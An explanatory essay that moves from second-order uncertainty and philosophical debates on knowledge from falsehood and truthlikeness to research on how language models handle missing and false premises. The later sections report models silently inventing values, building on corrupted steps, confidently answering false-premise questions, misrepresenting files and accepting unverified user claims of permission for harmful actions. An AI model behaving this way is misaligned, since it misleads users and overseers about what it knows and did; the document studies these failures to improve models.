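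It is hard to find a training score that rewards a network for honest second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a probability. Suppose one network puts all its probability on a coin's chance of heads being exactly 0.5, and another spreads it evenly over every chance from 0 to 1. Both give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, so a score for that prediction penalizes them equally, whichever way the coin lands. If the training data contain only one toss of each coin, a network can't learn from this score which kind of uncertainty to express. Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman argued in 2023 that no training score rewards honest second-order uncertainty in the way that the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved a similar result about ranges of probabilities.

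Experiments have had mixed results. In 2024, Maohao Shen and colleagues found that evidential networks can be good at recognizing unfamiliar inputs even though their uncertainty is unreliable. Uncertainty from a lack of evidence should disappear as the training data grow, but in these networks it doesn't. In 2025, Shireen Manchingal and colleagues reported that networks that assign belief to sets of classes beat Bayesian networks and groups of ordinary networks in accuracy and in detecting unfamiliar pictures. Success at detecting unfamiliar pictures shows that the second number is useful for ranking inputs, but it doesn't show that the number is the right size.

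Several labels for the same input can provide the missing information. The two networks assign probabilities of 1/4 and 1/3 to two heads in a row, so pairs of tosses of the same coin can show which is right. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues used this idea in 2025 to define a form of calibration for second-order predictions, and proved that a developer can measure and achieve it with repeated independent labels. Most training sets have only one label per picture, but CIFAR-10H has about 50 human judgements for each of 10,000 small photographs.

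## Reasoning from false premises that are nearly true

In 2005 the philosopher Ted Warfield published an example in which a false premise seems to lead to knowledge. A speaker counts 53 people at his talk and concludes that his 100 handouts are enough. But he counted one person twice because she changed seats during the count, so only 52 people are there. His premise is wrong information, because it rules out the true number, but he still seems to know that he has enough handouts.

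A conclusion drawn from a false premise usually isn't knowledge, even if it happens to be true. In an example by Keith Lehrer, Smith has good evidence that his colleague Nogot owns a Ford, and concludes that someone in his office owns one. Nogot is only pretending to own one, but another colleague, Havit, does, unknown to Smith. Smith is right by luck, and hardly any philosophers think he knows his conclusion. Such examples are called *Gettier cases*, after Edmund Gettier, who published two in 1963. Anyone who credits the speaker with knowledge has to explain why the speaker has it and Smith doesn't.

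### Whether the false premise does the work

Warfield and Peter Klein accept that people can gain knowledge from false beliefs. In one of Klein's examples, a man remembers his secretary telling him on Friday that he has an appointment on Monday. She told him on Thursday, but Klein thinks he still knows about the appointment. If Klein is right, the example refutes *counter-closure*, Federico Luzzi's name for the principle that a person who knows a conclusion by inference must also know the premises. *Defeating Luzzi's dilemma* calls knowledge from falsehood the most pressing objection to counter-closure.

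Critics reply that the knowledge in such cases depends on a true belief close to the false one. *Knowledge Despite Falsehood* (Montminy, 2014) discusses another of Warfield's examples, in which a man with a meeting at 7:00 looks at his watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that he is not late. It is actually 2:56. Montminy argues that the man also believes, at least implicitly, that it is about three o'clock. That belief is true, and he could give up the belief that it is exactly 2:58 and still know that he is not late.

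Montminy supports this explanation by changing what the man knows about his watch. Suppose he has no idea how far off it might be when it is not exactly right. If he learned that it was not exactly 2:58, he would have no reason to think it was even roughly three. Montminy concludes that here the man never knew that he was on time. *There Is No Knowledge from Falsehood*, by Schnee, gives a case in which the luck is more obvious. Ellie's favourite show runs from six to seven. Her watch reads 6:30 and the time is 6:32, so she is right that the show is on. But she knows that when her watch is wrong, it is usually wrong by an hour or more. This time it happens to be only two minutes slow, so she is as lucky as Smith.

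In 2010, Branden Fitelson tried to construct a case that the critics could not explain. A man trusts his watch to be exactly right and a clock tower to be right within two minutes. At 2:56 he looks at the tower, but a passing truck blocks his view. A minute later he checks his watch, which is a minute slow and reads 2:56, and concludes that he is on time. Unknown to him, the tower clock has stopped at 2:56. If he had reasoned from "about 2:56", he would have got that belief from the stopped clock, and it would not have given him knowledge. He therefore seems to know that he is on time only because he relied on a falsehood.

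Schnee replies that this kind of dependence is common and proves little. Someone who drives to the ballpark because she falsely believes there is a game may notice a new restaurant on the way. She would not have known about the restaurant without the false belief, but she knows about it because she saw it. Similarly, the man's watch supports "about 2:56" whatever the tower would have led him to believe. Fitelson also has a stricter version, in which the man never forms approximate beliefs from his watch. Schnee answers that the man either has a good reason for this, such as a watch like Ellie's, or trusts his watch too much, and that he lacks knowledge in both cases.

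The critics have the better explanation, because the person's conclusion seems less like knowledge in versions of the case where he cannot rely on the error being small. Their weak point is the claim that people actually hold the approximate beliefs. Hofmann and Kohl (2025), in *No Knowledge from Falsehood but from Reflective Knowledge*, avoid this claim by giving the speaker two other premises, both true. One is that his count came to 53, and the other is that his counts in such a room are off by at most about five. Together, these beliefs about his counting support the conclusion that fewer than 100 people are present. This version also suits instruments, since a program can record a sensor's reading without treating it as exact.

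Other recent work also defends knowledge from falsehood. *Knowledge from Falsehood* (Turri 2019) tested a case in which a fan believes that an actress's green dress is blue and infers that it is not red. People attributed knowledge to the fan, but as Montminy had already pointed out, the intuition that someone knows a conclusion does not show which belief the knowledge rests on. In *Knowledge from Blindspots*, Borchert, Comesaña and Kearl look for false premises that no nearby truth could replace. They use *blindspots*, claims that could be true but that a particular person could not know, such as "it is raining and I do not know it". Even if their argument succeeds, such premises are very different from a miscount of an audience.

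*Knowing Falsely* (2022) defends the more radical view that people can know approximations that are strictly false, so the speaker might even know that there are 53 people. Azzouni (2024), in *Blur and Knowledge from Falsehood*, appeals to experiments in which neural networks recognized objects better after training on pictures blurred the way human peripheral vision is. These experiments are weaker support, because a blurred picture mostly lacks detail, which makes it more like an imprecise report than a false one.

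### Exact and approximate readings

The dispute depends partly on what the speaker means by "53". If he means exactly 53, he is wrong because he rules out the true number. If he means 53 give or take five, his statement leaves open every number from 48 to 58 and is imprecise but correct. Schnee has to specify that Ellie believes it is "(exactly)" six thirty for the same reason, since her belief might otherwise count as true within an ordinary margin of error.

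A listener who misjudges how exact a statement is meant to be can turn correct information into wrong information. Suppose a fire alarm empties a lecture room, and the speaker tells the warden that he had 53 people, meaning about 53. The warden counts 52 outside. If she takes "53" as exact, she sends a firefighter to look for a 53rd person who was never there. But if the speaker had checked 53 names against a list and she took his figure as rough, she might leave someone in the building.

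The number of digits in a figure is a poor guide to its intended precision. A digital watch displays the minute whether it is accurate to a second or to a quarter of an hour. A speaker who passes on a figure, or a program that stores one, should therefore include its margin of error so that the next user doesn't have to guess how precisely to take it.

### When a near miss is harmless

An agent can safely reason from a figure that may be slightly wrong if its conclusion holds for every value within the likely margin of error. The same check applies to an imprecise statement.

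If a count of 53 is likely to be off by no more than five, there are probably 48 to 58 people. A hundred handouts are enough for any number in that range, so the speaker's mistake is harmless. But if he has only 52 handouts, he will conclude from the count of 53 that he is one short. This is false, because there are actually 52 people and his count was off by one. He can see the risk of such an error from the range, since 52 handouts are enough for 48 to 52 people but not for 53 to 58. He can count again, or print six more copies to cover the whole range.

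Ellie's watch works the same way. If it is accurate to within a few minutes, a reading of 6:30 is good evidence that her show is on, but a reading of 6:59 is not. In a 1988 example from Risto Hilpinen, a mother's thermometer reads 40 degrees when her son's temperature is 39.2. He has a fever if his temperature is above 37. If the thermometer can be wrong by up to 0.8 degrees, she can safely conclude that he has a fever from any reading above 37.8.

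Checking only the ends of the range is not always enough. Suppose the speaker wants to know whether the audience can split into pairs with nobody left over. Both 48 and 58 are even, but the range also includes odd numbers. The speaker can't answer this question from a count that could be off by even one person.

Calculation can also enlarge a small error. Suppose a copier prints each page correctly with probability y, independently of the others. On average, the number of pages it prints up to and including the first faulty one is

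1/(1 − y).

This is 100 if y = 0.99 and 50 if y = 0.98. An error of about 1% in y doubles the answer because the formula divides by the fault rate, 1 − y, which is twice as high at 0.98 as at 0.99. Where faults are common, an error of 0.01 changes the answer little: the formula gives 2 for y = 0.50 and about 1.96 for y = 0.49. If the speaker knows only that y is within 0.01 of 0.99, he can conclude that the average is at least 50, but he cannot set an upper limit, because y could be 1 and such a copier never makes a fault.

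A premise's distance from the truth therefore does not determine whether it is safe to use. The count of 53 is equally wrong whether the speaker has 100 handouts or 52. Bernecker (2022), in *Knowledge from Falsehood and Truth-Closeness*, reaches a similar conclusion about knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith believes that Jones will get a job and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Allowing for a miscount of one, Smith concludes that whoever is hired has between nine and eleven coins. Smith gets the job instead, and he happens to have nine coins. His conclusion is true and ten is close to nine, but the conclusion is not knowledge, because he allowed for an error in the number of coins but not about who would be hired. An agent therefore has to apply the test to every premise.

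Peter Baumann proposed in 2020 that a falsehood is harmless if a rougher method was also available and would have led to the same true conclusion. For instance, the speaker could have estimated at most 15 people in one part of the room, 20 in another and 30 in a third, a total still far below 100. Bernecker objects that Smith had a rougher method in the Ford case too. Smith could have noticed some Fords in the company car park and reasoned from Ford's share of the market. That would have given him the right conclusion, but the belief he based on Nogot is still not knowledge.

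The tolerance test gives the right result for Nogot without a measure of distance. If Smith's premise is wrong, the most likely reason is that Nogot has misled him, and in that case Smith has no evidence that anyone in the office owns a Ford. But the test requires a realistic idea of how the premise might be wrong, which is easier to get when the premise rests on a count or a thermometer reading than when it rests on a colleague's honesty.

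### Popper's definition of truthlikeness

The tolerance test applies to one conclusion at a time, but people also compare false claims without a particular conclusion in mind. There are eight planets in the solar system, so "nine" and "nine billion" are both false, but "nine" is much closer to the truth. Philosophers call this closeness *truthlikeness* or *verisimilitude*. It differs from confidence, since someone certain that there are eight planets gives both false answers a probability of 0.

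The philosopher Karl Popper wanted a definition of truthlikeness that would apply to science. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes his remark that Einstein sometimes wished to say that his own theory of gravity was probably not true but was a better approximation than Newton's. In the early 1960s Popper proposed that theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies more true statements without implying any false ones that B does not, or implies fewer false statements while still implying all the true ones that B does.

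In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Claim A is "cold, rainy and windy" and claim B is "cold, dry and windy". A seems closer to the truth because it implies that it is rainy, and B does not. But A also has a false consequence that B lacks, "it is rainy and cold", so the definition does not rank A above B.

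B's additional mistake also gives it an additional true consequence. B implies "if it is cold, it is dry", which does not follow from A and is true as a material conditional because it is not cold. Oddie and Cevolani (2022) give the general proof in *Why Popper's definition of truthlikeness fails*. Let A and B be any two false theories, and let f be any false consequence of A.

- If A has a true consequence a that B lacks, then "a and f" is a false consequence of A that B lacks.
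- If B has a false consequence g that A lacks, then "if f then g" is a true consequence of B that A lacks.

A therefore cannot improve on B in one respect without doing worse in the other. The definition also never ranks a falsehood as high as a truism such as "it is either rainy or not", which gives no information about the weather.

Popper considered measuring a theory's closeness to the truth by its true consequences alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) explains that this fails because adding any claim to a false theory adds true consequences, so "there are nine planets, all made of green cheese" would count as closer to the truth than "there are nine planets". According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually responded to the theorem by saying that a precise definition was unnecessary.

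### Measuring similarity to the truth

Tichý and Hilpinen started instead with how similar each possibility is to the actual one. In the weather example, the simplest way to measure this is to count mistakes. "Cold, rainy and windy" has one mistake, "cold, dry and windy" has two, and "cold, dry and still" has three. This gives the ranking that Popper wanted.

A claim that leaves several possibilities open needs a further rule to combine their distances from the truth. One rule averages them. Ilkka Niiniluoto's rule adds them up, then averages this sum with the smallest distance. In the table, a lower number means the claim is closer to the truth.

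| Claim, if it is hot, rainy and windy | True | Average distance | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot and rainy | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| hot, rainy and still | no | 1 | 1 |
| hot | yes | 1 | 2 |
| hot or dry, or both | yes | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| cold and dry | no | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| cold, dry and still | no | 3 | 3 |

Both measures rank the false "hot, rainy and still" above the true but weak "hot or dry", but they disagree about whether it also ranks above "hot". They also disagree about someone who wrongly believes that it is cold and dry and then wrongly adds that it is still. On the average measure he moves away from the truth, but on Niiniluoto's he moves towards it because his belief has become more specific. Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner think the main defect of the similarity approach is that it lacks an objective way to choose such a rule. Combining the approach with Popper's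 ideas does not solve the problem. Oddie (2013) proves in *The content, consequence and likeness approaches to verisimilitude* that adding the requirements of those ideas to a strong form of the similarity approach makes the ranking trivial again.

Similarity measures also show that a true report can move a false belief further from the truth. Suppose an agent believes there are either 7 or 100 planets. It then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7, and concludes that there are 100. The average distance between the numbers it considers possible and the true number, eight, has risen from 46.5 to 92.

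### Miller's objection

Miller argued that these rankings depend on the language used to state the claims. Call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Stating whether it is hot, whether it is Minnesotan and whether it is Arizonan is enough to describe any weather in the example. The actual weather is all three. The table counts each claim's mistakes in both languages.

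| Claim | Mistakes about hot, rainy, windy | Mistakes about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| cold, rainy and windy | 1 | 3 |
| cold, dry and windy | 2 | 2 |
| cold, dry and still | 3 | 1 |

The ranking is reversed, although each row describes the same weather in both languages. A speaker of the other language could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither", so the fact that "Minnesotan" is a compound of simpler terms in the first language is no reason to prefer that language's ranking.

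One reply is that only some terms correspond to real divisions in nature. The philosopher David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which ones. Tichý instead argued that the two languages express different claims, because each arranges the possibilities differently. That removes the contradiction, but it also means that speakers of the two languages cannot compare their theories at all.

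The objection does not depend on artificial words, since it also arises with two natural scales. Suppose the copier's true y is 0.98, and two technicians estimate it as 0.99 and 0.96. The estimate of 0.99 is closer. But the true average number of pages up to the first fault is 50, and the estimates imply 100 and 25, so 0.96 is closer on this scale.

Miller's objection is strong against the idea that every false theory has a single degree of truthlikeness, regardless of what anyone wants to know. It is less damaging in practice, because the question being asked usually determines which scale to use. A speaker who has to order paper needs to know the number of pages, so for that purpose the technician who estimated 0.96 made the less serious error.

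### An imprecise truth or a precise near miss

Suppose an agent must choose between reporting "48 to 58 people", which is true, and "exactly 53", which is off by one. The true range is the safer premise, because further true reports can only narrow it. If the agent learns that the room holds at most 52 people, it can narrow the range to 48 to 52. An agent that had accepted "exactly 53" would face a contradiction, and might reject the report about the room instead of its own count.

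A false premise that is nearly true can be more useful than a true one that carries little information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares "there are nine planets" with its negation, that the number is either less or greater than nine. The negation is true but leaves open every number except nine, while the false claim is off by only one.

Philosophers disagree about whether being nearly right has any value of its own. James Joyce argued in 1998 that the accuracy of a person's beliefs depends only on which are true and how strongly the person holds them. He accepted that Kepler's view of the earth's orbit was more accurate than Copernicus's, but attributed this to the other truths it supported, such as the fact that the earth's average distance from the sun varies with the season. This explanation fails if all consequences count equally. "Nine planets" and "nine billion planets"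 each rule out every answer but one, so each has as many true consequences about the number of planets as the other, and as many false ones. Joyce would need to give some consequences more weight and justify doing so without assuming that nine is closer than nine billion to the true number, eight.

An agent that knows its margin of error can report "53, give or take five". This gives a host setting out chairs a number to start with, shows how far to trust it, and gives anyone who reasons further a range that contains the truth. If the agent can give only one number, a near miss can still be the better answer, as long as the user would make the same decision for any value within the likely error.

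## How language models handle missing premises and false premises

An agent can deal with a missing or doubtful premise only if it notices the problem. Language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often fail to notice it. If a question lacks a necessary fact or assumes a false one, they may still answer fluently without mentioning the problem. They are especially likely to do this when the question gives them something to calculate with.

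### Unsupported premises

Most tests of how models handle missing premises remove a fact from a problem and check whether the model declines to answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) instead added facts that the problem did not support. In one arithmetic problem, Jones has 14 items, and the problem does not mention money. When Madiraju added "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for the total in dollars, a model correctly answered that it could not be determined. When the added words gave a price of $3 each, the same model answered $42 and did not mention that the original problem gave no price.

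Both additions are unsupported premises, but only the price can be used in a calculation. Madiraju also varied whether the premise was about a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentions. This produced four kinds of question, and four models were each given 150 of each kind. The table shows the results for premises about people in the problem. A response counts as flagged if it said the question was unanswerable, and as answered if it gave an answer. Some responses did both.

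| Model | Flagged, unusable premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, unusable premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% | 55% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% | 47% | 47% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 74% | 19% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% | 79% | 23% | 49% |

Across all the comparisons, including those about absent people, flagging was 8 to 30 percentage points lower when the premise was usable, and answering was 9 to 37 points higher. The models are small, with at most 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Within each family, the larger model had a smaller gap in flagging, but every model still had one.

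Madiraju points out that the added premises are unsupported, not shown to be false, and that the models had no instruction to rely only on the original problem. Someone who asks what 14 items would bring in at $3 each is entitled to set the price, and answering $42 is then fair conditional reasoning. The same answer is a mistake if the price comes from an unreliable web page, or if the user wants an answer based only on a particular document. In a version with questions about short passages, models sometimes falsely claimed that the passage stated the invented fact, which is harder to excuse.

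The percentages are approximate because Madiraju scored the responses by searching for set phrases and checked only 40 by hand. That check led to a correction that made the effect larger.

Wording also affects how often a model flags a missing fact. Madiraju compared questions that ask for the fact with questions that assert it as a premise. Gemma-4-E2B flagged 87% of the arithmetic problems when the question asked for the fact, but only 49% when the question asserted it. On the passage questions, its rate fell from 95% to 53%. The two Qwen models flagged at least 94% of the passage questions either way, so the evidence for the effect on passages comes from one small model.

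### Deleted and corrupted steps

In another experiment, Madiraju tested wrong premises. Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. Madiraju either deleted one intermediate quantity from such a solution or replaced it with a wrong one, and measured how often Gemma-4-E2B still reached the correct answer.

| Position of the step | Correct after deletion | Correct after corruption |
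|---|---|---|
| early | 42% | 19% |
| middle | 78% | 23% |
| late | 98% | 35% |

The model has to work out a deleted quantity again, and it often succeeds. If the quantity is corrupted instead, the model can continue from the wrong figure, and it flagged the error only 34% of the time. This low rate is stronger evidence of a fault than the $3 price, because the wrong figure conflicts with the problem and the model had everything it needed to check it. However, Madiraju tested only the smallest of the four models this way.

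Developers also use models to judge solutions, so Madiraju gave the four models worked solutions and asked whether the answer followed. The models passed 78% to 99% of the solutions that lacked a required step, which is partly defensible because a reader can sometimes infer the missing step. Gemma-4-26B rejected 29% of solutions with an invented fact, 5% of those with a deleted step and 2% of intact ones. Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would be more lenient towards invented facts than towards missing steps. The smaller judges did not distinguish the two faults, and Qwen2.5-3B passed almost everything.

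### Asking, conditioning and correcting

Once a model has noticed a fault, the best response depends on what kind of fault it is. Suppose that Olivia answers all ten problems in a contest, gains 5 points for each correct answer, loses 2 for each wrong one and scores 29. She must have got seven right. If the question leaves out the points, no single number follows. But if a correct answer gains *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, the number of correct answers is

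(29 + 10b) / (a + b).

This conditional answer works when a premise is missing because it is correct for every scoring rule the question allows. A user who knows the rule can put in the values and finish the calculation.

A false premise calls for a correction. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How many eggs do tigers lay?" No missing value would make the question answerable. As a material conditional, "if tigers lay eggs, they lay three" is true, but so is the same sentence with any other number, and answering this way would leave the user believing that tigers lay eggs. A helpful response corrects that belief and adds that tigers give birth to two to four cubs.

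When a premise is unsupported, like the $3 price, a model can give an answer that is conditional on it and state where the premise came from, for example, "$42 at the price you gave, though the problem doesn't include a price."

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to respond to missing premises in this more useful way. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better responses so that it produces more of them. The table shows their five types of response, with examples for Olivia's contest. They used the rewards in training and the scores in testing.

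| Response | Example | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| invents the missing value silently | "Seven." | −1.0 | 0 |
| states an assumption | "Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and minus 2 for a wrong one, seven." | −0.3 | 25 |
| abstains | "The question does not give the scoring rule." | 0.3 | 50 |
| gives a conditional answer | the formula above | 0.6 | 75 |
| asks for the missing premise | "How many points does each answer gain or lose?" | 1.0 | 100 |

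Asking the user deserves the highest reward if they can reply and know the answer. Otherwise, the formula is more useful. Penalizing a stated assumption is also debatable, because "assuming 5 points and minus 2, seven" is correct under that scoring rule and much less misleading than "seven" alone.

Tong and colleagues generated 120,000 training problems by removing or altering a necessary condition in ordinary ones. About 30% of the questions in their training mix lacked a premise. They compared their method with training that rewarded only correct answers to complete problems, and with training that rewarded "I don't know" on incomplete ones. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 274 new problems with faulty premises and on GSM8K, a standard set of ordinary arithmetic problems.

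| Training | Missing-premise score | Ordinary problems correct |
|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 22.81 | 83.69% |
| correct answers only | 8.66 | 93.85% |
| refusal | 48.72 | 88.02% |
| ask, condition or abstain | 51.73 | 91.50% |

Training on correct answers alone made the model better at ordinary problems but much worse at incomplete ones, as expected when the reward never favours declining to answer. The gain over refusal training is less impressive. A model that abstained on every incomplete problem would score 50, so 51.73 shows only a modest net move towards asking and conditional answers. With Qwen3-14B the gain was larger, from 49.43 to 57.20. The scoring also favours the new method, because it ranks responses the same way as the training did. The new method has a clearer advantage on ordinary problems, where it lost less accuracy than refusal training did.

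In a shorter training run, raising the share of incomplete problems from 10% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 28 to 53 but cut accuracy on ordinary arithmetic from 92% to 82%.

Tong and colleagues trained only models with 8 or 14 billion parameters but also tested larger ones without the special training. GPT-5 scored highest, with 20.07. Qwen3-235B, Qwen-Plus, Qwen3-Next-80B, Qwen2.5-72B, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B scored between 4 and 12. Size alone therefore did not solve the problem in these models, though stronger models are now available.

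### False presuppositions

A presupposition is something a question takes for granted, such as that tigers lay eggs. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested how models respond to false presuppositions. They turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests at five levels of insistence, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. The table shows how often six models disagreed with false claims, averaged over the five levels, with and without reasoning (intermediate steps that a model writes before it responds). For GPT-5 Mini, the first column shows minimal reasoning.

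| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 55% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 74% |

Even with reasoning, the models left 26% to 42% of false claims unchallenged, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. Some of these failures probably have causes other than deference to the user. A neutral question presupposes nothing, so a wrong answer to it probably reflects a lack of knowledge. At the other extreme, a model that writes a one-sided article has done what the user asked, but readers still get no warning that the claim is false.

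Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning expressed uncertainty. In most of those, the model then introduced a small error while gathering supporting evidence and built on it in later steps. Madiraju's corrupted steps had a similar effect, but here the models made the errors themselves.

Small models can differ greatly from each other. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the language model that Apple lets developers build into apps, which has about three billion parameters and runs on the user's device. They asked it 110 questions with false premises, such as the existence of something that does not exist. It answered 69% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined or corrected the premise in the rest. It also refused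 18% of harmless requests to summarize a text, so a general reluctance to decline does not explain why it answered so many of the false-premise questions.

On the same 110 questions, Gemma-3-4B answered confidently 26% of the time, Llama-3.2-3B 13% and Ministral-3B 7%. A small model therefore need not have a rate as high as Apple's. The comparison is imperfect because it leaves out less confident answers and the models ran on different software.

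### Getting models to check

Telling a model to check each question before answering can make it less accurate. When Madiraju instructed Gemma-4-E2B to label every question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested only one prompt on one small model, so other prompts may work better.

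Such checks fail partly because models are poor at recognizing false premises even when asked directly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used real questions from Reddit, half of them with a false presupposition. When asked how likely each question was to be sound, meaning free of false presuppositions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.93 for the sound questions and 0.84 for the others. Across five models, this check ranked a sound question above a faulty one between 43% and 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' internal signals did somewhat better, so a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect all the information it has.

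*Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checking of presuppositions makes models worse at answering questions in general. To see how this can happen, suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have a false premise, and that a check flags 60% of them but also flags 10% of the sound questions. It would flag 30 questions correctly and 95 by mistake.

Permitting the model to decline can help more. On another set of unanswerable problems, Tong and colleagues' version of Qwen3-8B trained only on correct answers scored 8.84, which means it abstained on at most 18% of them. When they added an instruction to reply "I don't know" if it did not know, it declined 74%. The model could evidently detect that something was wrong with many of these problems, but it did not normally decline them without the instruction.

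Pandey and colleagues' program asks the model the same question several times and declines to answer if the responses differ, rather than asking the model about its own reliability. This cut the rate of confident answers to false-premise questions from 75% to 3%, probably because a model that invents an answer tends to invent a different one each time. The method takes several times as much computation and cannot catch a false answer that the model gives consistently.

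### Reasoning and abstention

In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline to answer unanswerable questions. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes it as combining 20 datasets and covering six reasons a question may be unanswerable, including missing context. It also contains answerable questions, so a model cannot do well by always abstaining. According to *EARS* (2026), its main finding was that even strong reasoning models frequently answer when they should abstain.

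*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) traces this weakness to training. Seven reasoning models tended to do worse at abstaining than at answering, while versions trained only to follow instructions tended to do better at abstaining. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so the extra reasoning did not lead them to stop.

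Reasoning thus seems to help models refute false claims but not recognize missing information. A likely explanation is that reasoning training rewards definite answers, which include refutations but not abstentions. Sathyanathan and colleagues' results for partly true claims fit this explanation. The right response to those claims was neutral, and GPT-OSS 20B gave it 26% of the time without reasoning but only 8% with it.

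Models have particular difficulty with ambiguous requests. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on thousands of images paired with instructions for a robot. The models abstained on 41% of tasks where the object was missing, but on only 3% of tasks where the instruction could refer to more than one object. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 abstain less. Xie and colleagues found a similar gap with written questions. Without access to search, nine models abstained on 70% of questions with a false premise, but on only 28% of questions with missing or ambiguous context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?"

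Madiraju's distinction between usable and unusable premises may explain the gap. A robot cannot pick up a cup that is not there, but if there are two cups, it can pick up either. Similarly, a model can answer the question about Georgia by assuming that the user means the country. The better response is conditional, giving Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. To respond that way, a model has to identify why the question is uncertain, and *EARS* cites an earlier benchmark on which models struggled to do that.

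### Results from stronger models

Stronger models do better on several of these tests, though most of the evidence comes from their developers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results from the AI company Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

BullshitBench is a public test made up of questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Three models judge the responses and, as Arena describes, separate clear objections from responses that notice a problem but answer anyway. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted at least half of these questions until the third quarter of 2025. Claude models then began to object to more than 70%, far more than the GPT and Gemini models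 did.

In July 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 would report flaws in data it had to analyse. Some datasets had missing values, and some came with code that replaced broken measurements with 0, which turns missing information into wrong information. The model reported the problem in every case, as did Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. In another test, a colleague supplied a faulty command and asked for a similar one. Opus 5 nearly always consulted the documentation instead of guessing from the example.

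These results suggest that small models' failures on planted errors are not a permanent limit. They don't show that the problem is solved, because the planted errors were obvious and Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports mixed results. The model misrepresented files and earlier messages less often than its predecessors, but it declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

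### Retrieved documents

Many assistants search for documents before they answer, which can supply a missing premise but can also introduce irrelevant or false ones. Xie and colleagues compared nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models were GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, Hermes3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-24B. Search raised their average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On unanswerable questions, the average share on which they correctly abstained fell from a reported 54.7% to 47.7%, although the paper's figures for the nine models without search average 53.6%.

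Much of that decline comes from Hermes3-3B, which abstained on 61% of unanswerable questions without search and 28% with it. The average for the other eight models fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. For most of these models, search greatly improved answers and only slightly reduced abstention.

Irrelevant search results made models search more without benefit, while documents containing evidence against an answer made them more likely to abstain. This is reasonable in an open world. Failing to find the number of eggs that tigers lay proves little, but a page explaining that tigers bear live young shows that they lay none.

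These experiments do not show whether models give reliable documents more weight than unreliable ones, as an agent that discounts its sources would. Madiraju cites a 2024 study in which models adopted outside evidence when it was coherent and convincing, but a false or outdated document can be both. A direct test would change only a document's stated source or date. It would also need to separate trust in documents from agreement with the user, which *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) argues are not interchangeable.

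Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than Opus 5 to accept a user's unverifiable claim to have permission for a harmful action. Mythos 5.1 was newer and did better on most capability tests, so greater capability alone did not make it more cautious about accepting such claims.

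## How precise an answer should be

An agent that does not know a fact exactly can often still give a less precise answer. For example, a language model may not know the day Albert Einstein was born but may know that the year was 1879. *Granularity* is the level of detail of an answer, such as day, year or century. A finer answer is more useful if it is right but is more likely to be wrong, so the agent has to decide how much detail to give.

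### Levi's trade between error and information

The philosopher Isaac Levi treated this choice as a decision problem in his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). An inquirer wants to avoid error, but could avoid every error by never ruling anything out, so information must count for something too. Suppose the possibility set has n members, all equally informative to rule out, and an answer A leaves k of them open. On Levi's account, the expected value of the answer is

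P(A) − q × k/n,

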